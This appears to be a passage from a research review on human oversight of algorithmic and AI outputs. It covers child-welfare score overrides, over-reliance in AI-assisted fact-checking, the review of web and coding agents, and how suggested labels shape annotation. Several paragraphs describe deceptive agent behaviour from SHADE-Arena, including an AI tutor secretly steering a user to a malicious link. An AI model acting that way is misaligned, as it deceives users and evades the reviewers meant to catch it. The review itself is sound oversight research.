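In April 2022 the county told the researchers that its own analyses used different records, and that these more reliably identified individual children and families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated every calculation with the data the county recommended. The table gives both sets of results.

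| Measure | First analysis | County's recommended data |
|---|---|---|
| Entries after launch (one child in one report) | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Score alone: Black and White children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff with the tool: Black and White children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Staff before the tool: Black and White children investigated | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
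| Decisions counted as accurate: score alone, staff with the tool | 51.0%, 46.5% | 48.4%, 50.4% |

The main finding held, with a gap of 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 for staff. But the apparent rise in investigations after the launch disappeared, and staff now seemed slightly more accurate than the score instead of less. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. They counted an investigation as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, but screeners were not trying to predict either outcome.

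The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in the gaps. Cheng and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 15 partly because the rule would then select about as many children for investigation as staff did. In the newer data, the rule would have selected 58 percent of children, while staff investigated about 47 percent of Black and White children. Of the thresholds Cheng and colleagues tried, 15 also gave the second-widest gap. Still, using the score alone would very likely have widened the gap. A rule that selected only children above the mandatory threshold, about a quarter of the total, would have produced a gap of 11.7 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simulation, which held the number of investigations constant, also produced a wider gap than staff did.

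Overrides may not have made decisions more equal than they were before the tool. In the newer data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 afterwards, so staff may have kept deciding much as before. Rittenhouse and colleagues, by contrast, credited the tool with narrowing the gap, as did Grimon and Mills for low-scoring Black children in Colorado. Where staff decisions are less equal than decisions based on the score would be, overrides can preserve a disparity.

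In the interviews, six screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they had little. Black families in the county tend to have more such history, so giving it less weight would narrow the racial gap even if nobody was thinking about race. Five screeners said they did consider race, to allow for biased reporting, while one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations came three to five years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown staff figures on the racial gap before asking about fairness. Staff who had just learned that their decisions reduced the gap may have found it easy to think of a reason that reflected well on them.

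A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If some of the Black children whose reports staff closed were in danger, closing those reports narrowed the gap but left these children without help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate warranted differences from unwarranted ones.

### What an override records

Even counting overrides is difficult. Cheng and colleagues reported that supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children who scored high enough for the mandatory flag, while the county's figures imply that they screened out 39 percent of flagged reports. Their analysis counted children instead of reports, and its data overstated how often staff investigated. It also used recalculated scores, so some of its "overrides" were probably reports on which the flag never appeared because of the software fault.

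A genuine override can have several meanings, and they have different implications for the model.

| Reason for the override | Example | Implication for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Detected error | The file lists five earlier reports, but the software counted none | The score is wrong, and correct inputs would fix it |
| Fact outside the model | The father whose record raised the score has no contact with the child | The score fits its inputs but not this child |
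| Different goal | The child may enter foster care within two years but is safe now | The score may be right |
| Rule of the office | Staff can deal with the new concern in an assessment that is already open | None |

The last row comes from Douglas County, where teams closed four reports because the families were already in contact with social workers or a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules allowed staff to add new concerns to an ongoing assessment. An override can have more than one reason, and the reason a screener writes down may not be the deciding one.

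If a developer retrained the model to treat every override as a correction, it would learn from the case of the jailed father to give lower scores to families with similar records. The screener was right to override the score in that case, but the model has no information about whether a father is in contact with his child, so it would also lower the scores of families in which a dangerous father is at home. An override based on an office rule would do similar damage, because the model would treat an administrative convenience as evidence of safety.

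Allegheny already asks screeners to record their reasons for overriding the score, but those who expect a dismissive reply have little motive to write them carefully. The risk and safety ratings that screeners enter before seeing the score are more useful for telling whether they used their own judgment or deferred to the tool. If a screener rated a family as low-risk, a later decision to close the report is more likely to reflect their own judgment. If they rated the family as high-risk but closed the report after seeing a low score, they may have deferred. That decision would count as agreement with the tool, so a developer who examined only the overrides would miss it.

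## Experiments with raters who saw an AI's verdict

The hotline's records don't show what people would have decided without the machine's answer, or whether that answer was right. Experiments on checking AI outputs can provide both. Researchers choose items whose correct answers they know and show an AI's opinion to only some of the raters. They can then compare the two groups separately on the items the AI got right, where its help should be useful, and on the items it got wrong, where over-reliance would appear.

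### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. For example, a rater might judge the statement that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae, taken from an answer about why some lakes are green. The raters came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and could search the web. Three trained fact-checkers also labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority label as correct.

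The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, that the researchers had trained to work in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs rated the sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" and the confidence was about 0.61.

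The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, while individual raters without help were right 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote among the raters of each sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. But as the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped faster than the raters'. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time.

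Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638 sentences and the raters' votes for these 280. The combination was 89.3 percent accurate, better than the AI or the raters alone. They picked the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Dividing the work this way makes it harder to help the raters. A sentence goes to a rater because the AI's confidence is low, so raters would see the AI's verdicts only where those verdicts are least reliable.

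### Evidence compared with verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each and nobody in more than one. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- one group saw only the search results;
- one saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence;
- six saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence;
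- one saw a "debate", with one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The instructions warned assisted raters that the information could be misleading. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences in three of the conditions.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
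| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but it cut the odds of a correct rating by more than half when the AI was wrong (log-odds coefficient −0.768, p < 0.001). Of every 100 mistakes the AI made on these sentences, raters working alone caught about 61, and raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts caught about 45, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing. The 45 percent in the table is calculated from the other two figures in its row, and the coefficient implies a similar number.

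Showing confidence scores did not prevent raters from doing worse when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw the scores along with the evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 84 percent of the time when the AI was right, but their odds of a correct rating fell by 47 percent when it was wrong (coefficient −0.636). Showing a verdict and a confidence score without any evidence or reasoning cut those odds by 30 percent (−0.356, p = 0.042). A verdict on its own, or reasoning without a verdict, also seemed to lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, but those falls could be due to chance.

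Overall accuracy hides most of this. With reasoning and verdicts, raters gained about 15 points on the sentences the AI got right and lost about 16 on those it got wrong. Because the AI was right on 60.5 percent of the sentences, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the small overall rise was not statistically significant. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time and both effects stayed the same size, average accuracy would rise by more than 11 points. The help would then look excellent, even though raters would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than they did without the reasoning and verdicts.

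Showing raters the evidence may have been safer than showing them the verdict because the AI could find a sound quotation and draw the wrong conclusion from it, while a rater who saw only the quotation could draw the right one. Raters with evidence also spent more time on each sentence than unaided raters. Time alone does not explain their gain, because raters who saw only search results took the longest and did no better than unaided raters.

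The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The improvement with evidence has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the nine kinds of help had an effect, the chance of at least one comparison looking this good could still be up to about one in five. The losses with reasoning and verdicts are much less likely to be due to chance. Errors in the reference labels could exaggerate these losses, because a rater whom the AI rightly persuaded would be marked wrong wherever the trained fact-checkers had made a mistake. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, so label errors probably account for little of the loss.

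### Debate and bonus payments

The debate condition removed the over-reliance but also the benefit. Raters who saw arguments for both sides were right 64.9 percent of the time, slightly below the unaided group, and their accuracy did not differ significantly by whether the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next longest form of help. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for a side, so we can learn little from the result about debate between models trained for it.

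Jain and colleagues tested whether raters had copied wrong verdicts out of carelessness, since their pay had not depended on their answers. They offered new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right 67 percent of the time with the bonus, up from 61 percent without it. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences. Their odds of being right were about a third of those of unaided raters with the same bonus. The assisted groups worked a week later than the unaided one, so the comparison is not perfect, but the gap is too large for lack of effort alone to explain.

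### What changed with practice

In a follow-up experiment, 264 raters saw search results and evidence, with enough raters per sentence to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Replacing the unaided votes with these raised accuracy on the whole set from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. The AI alone was right on 87.7 percent.

Evidence may account for only part of those last two points. The unaided votes came from the first experiment, whereas many of the later raters had practised, because people could take part again. The comparison was fairer in a third wave, where raters from the same pool worked with and without help at the same time. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3 percent, combining the votes of raters with evidence gave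 90.5 percent, and the difference was no longer significant.

Seeing verdicts with confidence scores made practised raters less accurate on average on the 280 low-confidence sentences. They were right 74.1 percent of the time without help and 70.0 percent when they saw the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores (p = 0.004). Accuracy also fell when they saw all of these except the confidence scores, but that fall could have been due to chance.

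The more accurate raters are on their own, the more deferring to the same AI can hurt their accuracy. Suppose raters who are right 74.1 percent of the time copy the AI's verdict on 30 of every 100 sentences, chosen at random. Since the AI is right on only 60.5 percent of these sentences, the raters' accuracy would fall to 70.0 percent, the figure Jain and colleagues observed. The real raters probably did not copy at random, but the example shows how an AI's help can become harmful as raters improve, even if the AI and their tendency to defer stay the same.

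It is less certain that practice caused the improvement. Between waves, weaker raters may have left the pool, and some raters worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. In the third wave, one person could also take part in several conditions. Whatever the cause, developers may need to retest a form of help as the workforce changes, even if it worked when it was introduced.

### When an explanation replaces the source

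*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, found a similar pattern with different people and material. The researchers randomly assigned 162 people to three groups, all of which checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's answers with plausible false ones, so that about 30 percent were wrong.

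One group could read the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that a search method matched most closely to the answer. The third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The instructions described this model as a different AI that would check the answer.

The groups did not differ significantly in average accuracy, which was 86 percent with the article, 83 percent with the paragraphs and 81 percent with the explanation. But people who saw the explanation accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, though only about 70 percent were correct. The published accuracy and acceptance rates can be used to estimate roughly how often each group accepted correct and false answers.

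| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | False answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 41% |

As in the Google DeepMind study, the most leading form of help gave the best results on correct answers and by far the worst on false ones. People who saw the explanation took about 25 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 46 for people with the full article, and felt just as sure of their judgments. A manager who looked only at speed, confidence and average accuracy might well choose the explanations.

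However, the experiment was harsher than most real uses of AI help. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants expected an impartial check but often got an argument for the answer. They also could not open the article, so they had little to check a confident explanation against. The raters at Google DeepMind could search the web, and those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts also had its quotations. The raters with this AI help still missed more errors than those working alone, so access to sources does not remove the problem.

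The groups differed most on answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI's answer to avoid the effort of checking it. That would be a concern for the long, complicated outputs where raters most need help.

### Two suggested answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined whether people and AI could usefully share work beyond fact-checking. Jain also directed this project, so it is not a fully independent test. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with those of 420 people recruited through Prolific. Participants could use the internet and other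 AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so their "unaided" answers were not entirely free of AI influence.

Sending the questions the AI was unsure about to people barely improved accuracy. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best rule for dividing the questions between them reached 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones those were. On the deception transcripts it was useless, since in a pair of one correct and one incorrect AI answer, either was about equally likely to have the higher confidence. Routing by confidence worked at Google DeepMind because the AI there was less confident when it was likely to be wrong.

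Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed 46 new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in this part of the test, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the questions the AI had answered correctly, although these made up little more than a third of the total:

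| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Change in points | +17.4 (p = 0.006) | +5.3 (p = 0.213) |

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance because the suggestions did not significantly help participants where the AI was wrong. They found no over-reliance by the stricter definition, which is doing worse with help than without it. Participants failed to catch most of the AI's errors, but they had also missed them without the suggestions. The 95 percent interval for the change in performance runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 13, so a large loss is unlikely.

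The distinction affects what a developer should do. Raters at Google DeepMind could catch many of the AI's errors but lost some of that ability when they saw its verdicts, so hiding the verdicts would restore it. In the other study, hiding the AI's suggestions would have removed the gain on questions the AI got right, and people would still have missed about four in five of its errors. They needed more expertise, more time or better evidence.

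The difficulty of the questions may also explain why the suggestions did no measurable harm. Participants without suggestions were right on only 19 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, so they had few correct answers to lose. One of the two suggestions was presumably also right in some cases, since participants adopted a suggestion in 61 percent of their responses to these questions and 22 percent of those responses were correct. Among participants who rejected the suggestions, 29 percent were right, though they may have done better because they already knew the answer.

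Seeing an AI's suggestion can make people's answers less independent without changing their accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 people get a hard question wrong without help, and their wrong answers are scattered over several options. If 80 also get it wrong after seeing a suggestion, but 60 of them now give the AI's wrong answer, accuracy is the same. Anyone who compares the answers with the AI's will find much more agreement, however, and may take it as confirmation. This is contamination without over-reliance, and a test that measures only accuracy would not detect it.

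Suggestions also seem to have misled people on some questions. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and most people answered correctly without them but incorrectly with them. People could answer eight of these by searching the web. On 18 other questions, both suggestions were wrong but most people still answered correctly. Only a few people answered each question, so some majorities would change by chance, and the 15 are better treated as examples than as a measure of harm. They include tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where people could avoid the work by accepting a suggestion. Others, such as interpreting a cartoon caption, are partly a matter of taste, so it is harder to call a changed answer a mistake.

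### When the AI chooses the questions

The same study tested another kind of help, in which the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those where it had low confidence to a person, and then combined all the answers. This worked fairly well for questions that required several separate facts. Majority accuracy on the web-search questions was 55 percent, compared with 45 percent for people working alone.

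It failed on all 17 of the low-confidence deception transcripts in the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The assisting AI divided this transcript into ten questions on topics such as weeds and ground cover. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten correctly without considering it.

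Xu and colleagues report that the suggestions helped people more where the AI was right, but this method did not. They attribute the difference to people not seeing the model's answers. But the screen did show the AI's proposed answer to each smaller question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the model's answers. The gardening example shows that an AI can also influence a person's judgment by choosing what to ask, even if the person disagrees with everything it proposes.

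### Reviewing what AI agents do

AI systems increasingly act as "agents" that browse websites, edit files or send messages on people's behalf. A reviewer may then have to judge a long series of actions instead of one sentence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions. A few studies from 2026 have begun to test this, although none combines a large sample with AI assessments that are sometimes wrong.

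The deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study included transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent may secretly carry out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. Participants had to decide whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. On the 64 transcripts in the main test, the majority vote of unaided participants was right only 42 percent of the time. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the full collection were deceptive, so calling every one suspicious would probably have been more accurate. On the six transcripts where participants also saw the AI's suggestions, individual accuracy rose from 22 to 44 percent, but the AI alone was right on five of the six. Participants seem to have trusted the AI too little in these cases, though six transcripts are far too few to establish this.

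In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the finished work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In their first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate.

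The researchers then designed a display to make such errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, along with the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so reviewers saw the agent's assessment of its own work, including a green tick for any step it had wrongly recorded as complete.

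Twelve people each checked four results with the new display and four with the ordinary log of the agent's actions and screenshots. Half of the results were wrong. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display, at 77 percent compared with 73 percent for the log. The published averages imply that this difference came entirely from the correct results, since reviewers wrongly rejected two of 24 with the log and none with the new display. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either one.

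The display did make reviewers about 40 seconds faster on average when they caught an error. It also seems to have raised their average confidence in mistaken approvals, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few reviewers, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green ticks contributed to the rise. If the effect is real, an organisation that used reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals to recheck would miss more of the mistaken ones.

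Showing people what an agent has done, without an assessment of it, seems more promising. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. Some of the actions looked harmless on their own but broke the user's instructions because of earlier steps. For example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice records into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an allowed recipient, but the file contains records the user did not allow the agent to send.

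Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

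Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step only reorganised the facts and may have made no difference. After adjustment, the fall was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Reviewers had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the rules, because the statement of the combined effect left that out.

These results fit the finding that evidence is safer than a verdict, but they do not test it, because no group saw a verdict. The statements shown to volunteers were also always correct. In a separate test without volunteers, the software that would write such statements detected 89 percent of the violations. Nobody has yet shown what reviewers do with the other 11 percent, when a clear, well-organised statement leaves out the important fact. They might stop reading the log, as a screener might stop opening family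 records when the score is low.

Overseeing agents also requires deciding which actions a person should see. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reviews 18 actions, allows 8 and passes 10 to the user, including all 7 that go beyond the assigned task. This resembles the routing of uncertain sentences to raters, and it gives users information even if they never see the model's verdict. Once users learn that most of the actions they receive are improper, a request for approval works as a warning and its absence as reassurance.

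Experience may not protect people who review agents' work as it seemed to protect the fact-checkers, who became more accurate without help. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study of software developers who reviewed code changes written by AI. Over time, the developers approved more of the changes and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. They may have been checking less carefully, or the code may have improved. Planting known faults in some of the changes and counting how many the developers caught each month would help distinguish these explanations.

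## Experiments with annotators who saw suggested labels

Planting known faults would not work for many labelling tasks, because careful people can read the same text and label it differently. Suppose someone says they got vaccinated because their sister, a nurse, showed them the figures. One annotator might label the reason "family", and another "evidence". If an annotator switches labels after seeing a model's suggestion, the suggestion has biased the judgment, but nobody can mark the new label wrong. Researchers can still measure how much suggestions change the labels and how those changes affect later uses of the labels.

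### Labelling conversations about vaccines

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people recruited through Prolific. The main material was 200 quotations from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about vaccine decisions and the help available during the pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes, such as "Family & Friends" and "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quotation, choosing every label they thought applied, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

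One group worked without help. Three others saw the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had chosen for each quotation, each group in a different format:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags";
- the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- labels already highlighted among the answer options.

The researchers repeated the first format with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1. They also repeated it with 200 quotations from conversations in Boston, using a different set of 41 labels.

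People took longer with suggestions. They spent 54 seconds on each New York quotation without them, 66 with highlighted labels, and 78 or 79 with a line of text. An extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may account for some of the difference. With all three formats, people felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unassisted group. But the checks could not show whether people were deferring to the suggestions on harder quotations, because they used only labels on which nearly everyone had agreed in a pilot.

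### How far the labels moved

The table shows what share of a model's labels for the New York quotations the annotators also chose.

| What annotators saw | Chosen by at least 3 of 5 | Chosen by at least 4 of 5 | Chosen by all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's suggestions, range across the three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama's suggestions as text | 65% | 53% | 30% |

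Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions, in any of the three formats, roughly doubled the share of its labels that a majority of annotators chose. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, if any. Results for the three formats were within six percentage points of one another, and people rated the suggestions about equally helpful in each. Those who saw the heading without "AI" may have guessed the source anyway.

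Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity. All five annotators chose 38 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had highlighted for them, compared with 8 percent when they saw no suggestions, possibly because accepting a highlighted label takes less effort than rejecting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that effort mattered in a task that did have correct answers. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had apparently extracted from company reports, and they accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they flagged. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the amount of contamination may also depend on whom a developer recruits.

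A majority vote can increase the influence of a suggested label. Suppose each annotator has a 40 percent chance of choosing a label without help and a 70 percent chance after seeing it suggested. The chance that at least three of five annotators choose it then rises from 32 to 84 percent. Voting helps cancel mistakes that people make independently, but here the same suggestion pushes all five in the same direction.

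### Grading a model on labels it influenced

Developers often grade a model by comparing its labels with human ones. If the people saw the model's labels first, the evaluation becomes circular.

One New York quotation praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and for offering jobs. Annotators saw the suggested label "Employers", which the community workers had defined as a workplace influencing someone's decisions about health. The speaker mentions jobs but no such decision, so the label is debatable. Suppose two of five annotators choose it without seeing the suggestion, and three of five choose it after seeing it. A developer who used the majority's choice as the standard would count the suggestion as wrong with the first group's labels but correct with the second's, so the model's score would rise although the model had not changed.

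Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

F1 = 2 × labels in both sets ÷ (labels from the model + labels in the human standard)

GPT-4's average score over the 20 labels was 0.47 when compared with the unassisted annotators' labels and 0.79 when compared with those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

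The label "Basing decisions on data" shows how large the change could be. Unassisted annotators gave it to 4 of the 200 quotations, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text gave it to 19. GPT-4's score on this label rose from 0.36 to 0.81. The formula gives those scores if GPT-4 suggested the label 18 times and matched 4 of the unassisted annotators' labels and 15 of the assisted annotators' labels. Without suggestions, data was the least common of the three personal motivations for health decisions, but with them it tied for second. A health department could reach different conclusions about what persuaded residents, depending on which set of labels it used.

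The score rose most, from 0.20 to 0.76, for "Health Education & Support". Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 understood this label differently from the unassisted annotators. If so, people who saw its suggestions were partly adopting its definition. The score stayed at 0.81 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", on which GPT-4 and the unassisted annotators already largely agreed.

Using a different company's model to make the suggestions may not solve the problem. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students corrected the output of two programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. One program was right about 82.3 percent of words when judged against analyses that one student wrote from scratch and another reviewed, 89.2 percent against corrected versions of its own output, and 84.4 percent against corrected versions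 of the other program's output. The two programs tended to make some of the same choices, and the students left some of these uncorrected.

Berzak and colleagues also tested whether the suggestions had made the labels worse. Where the two versions differed, a student who did not know which was which preferred the one written from scratch between 57 and 64 percent of the time. Better labels are easier to identify in grammar than in conversations about vaccines because grammar has more settled rules. The vaccine experiment had no independent judge, so its higher scores could reflect better labels, deference to the suggestions, or both.

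### The case for suggestions

An annotator with 20 labels to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators inferred facts about speakers from what the speakers said. The labels they assigned were usually right, but they often missed about half of those that applied. For example, a model inferred that someone who complained "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was probably vegetarian, which the annotators had overlooked. The estimate comes from a subset chosen for its disagreements, however, so people probably missed fewer labels in the material as a whole.

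Unassisted crowd labels may also be a poor standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and the three doctoral students who ran the study labeled texts from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the students less. Careless or confused annotators may therefore partly explain GPT-4's low initial score on the vaccine conversations. GPT-4 and Llama also matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unassisted annotators. Both models may have labeled the quotations more accurately than the crowd did, or they may share biases.

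Trained people who agree with one another can still be wrong in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues had three trained coders and five models apply 72 labels to messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool. An education researcher with teaching experience then compared sets of labels without knowing who had produced them. When the researcher preferred one set, it was the human one 51.5 percent of the time. The preference varied greatly by label. The researcher endorsed 65 percent of the models' disputed uses of "Inquiry and Deep Questions" and 23 percent of the coders'. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the figures were 27 percent for the models and 86 percent for the coders.

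These percentages come from one expert and often from few comparisons, but they make it plausible that some suggestions improve human labels. They also vary by model. The expert preferred GPT-4o's labels to the coders' in 40 percent of decided comparisons, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8's in 59 percent. GPT-4, which supplied most of the suggestions in the vaccine experiment, is older than both.

The 15 additional uses of "Basing decisions on data" may be valid labels that unassisted people had missed, or people may have accepted a doubtful label because it was on the screen. The community workers who wrote the labels also labelled quotations from the conversations, so researchers could check which group of annotators came closer to the intended meanings. Researchers could also suggest plausible labels at random. If annotators accepted these almost as often as GPT-4's, deference would be the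 better explanation.

### Contamination without a correct answer

Coyne's three roles for raters imply that the harm from suggested labels depends on what the labels are for. Suggestions can help annotators apply a health department's definitions consistently. But if a developer wants to know how different people judge a hateful joke, suggestions that remove those differences cause harm, even if every annotator sincerely agrees with the new label. Agreement between annotators rises in both cases, so a researcher who treats high agreement as a sign of reliable labels cannot tell whether the suggestions helped or harmed.

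Some disagreement comes from vague instructions rather than different values. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one task, without showing anyone a model's answer, agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to distinguish useful agreement from a loss of disagreement. They asked 18 university volunteers to mark events in surveillance videos and label each one, including as normal or abnormal. AI suggestions cut the average time by 23 percent, perhaps because volunteers no longer had to mark every event from scratch. Volunteers also agreed more closely on when events began and ended, where small differences rarely matter, but the variety of their labels hardly changed.

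That is somewhat reassuring, but the variety of labels can stay the same while opinion shifts. If four of six people call an event normal without suggestions and four of six call it abnormal with them, the variety is identical but the majority has reversed. The volunteers changed the label on half of the suggested segments, so they were not simply accepting the suggestions. With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller influence.

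### Trained annotators and preference comparisons

Crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence because they have little training or stake in the result. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, tested five trained annotators on 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. The annotators identified the "frame", or background scene, that each word brings to mind. For example, the same sale can be framed as buying or selling.

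When the annotators revised a program's suggestions, they used an average of 81 different frames per document, compared with 68 when they worked from scratch. They also labelled more sentences when they had suggestions, and the number of different frames per sentence barely changed, so the higher total does not show that suggestions broadened their thinking.

The annotators accepted only 7 percent of the suggestions unchanged, but this figure overstates their independence because they could keep a suggested frame and edit its details. The similarity between their labels and the program's, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.63 when they worked alone and 0.78 when they revised its suggestions. Training therefore did not prevent a shift towards the program, even though the annotators corrected much of its work. The program was fairly weak, and the annotators might have followed a better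 one more closely. All five were co-authors of the study, so they may have been more alert than usual.

Experts already use such suggestions in medicine. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system that shows experts a model's answers while they assess the risk of bias in clinical trials. Its developers can count the experts' edits, but they left it to later research to study how the model's answers influence the ones experts don't edit.

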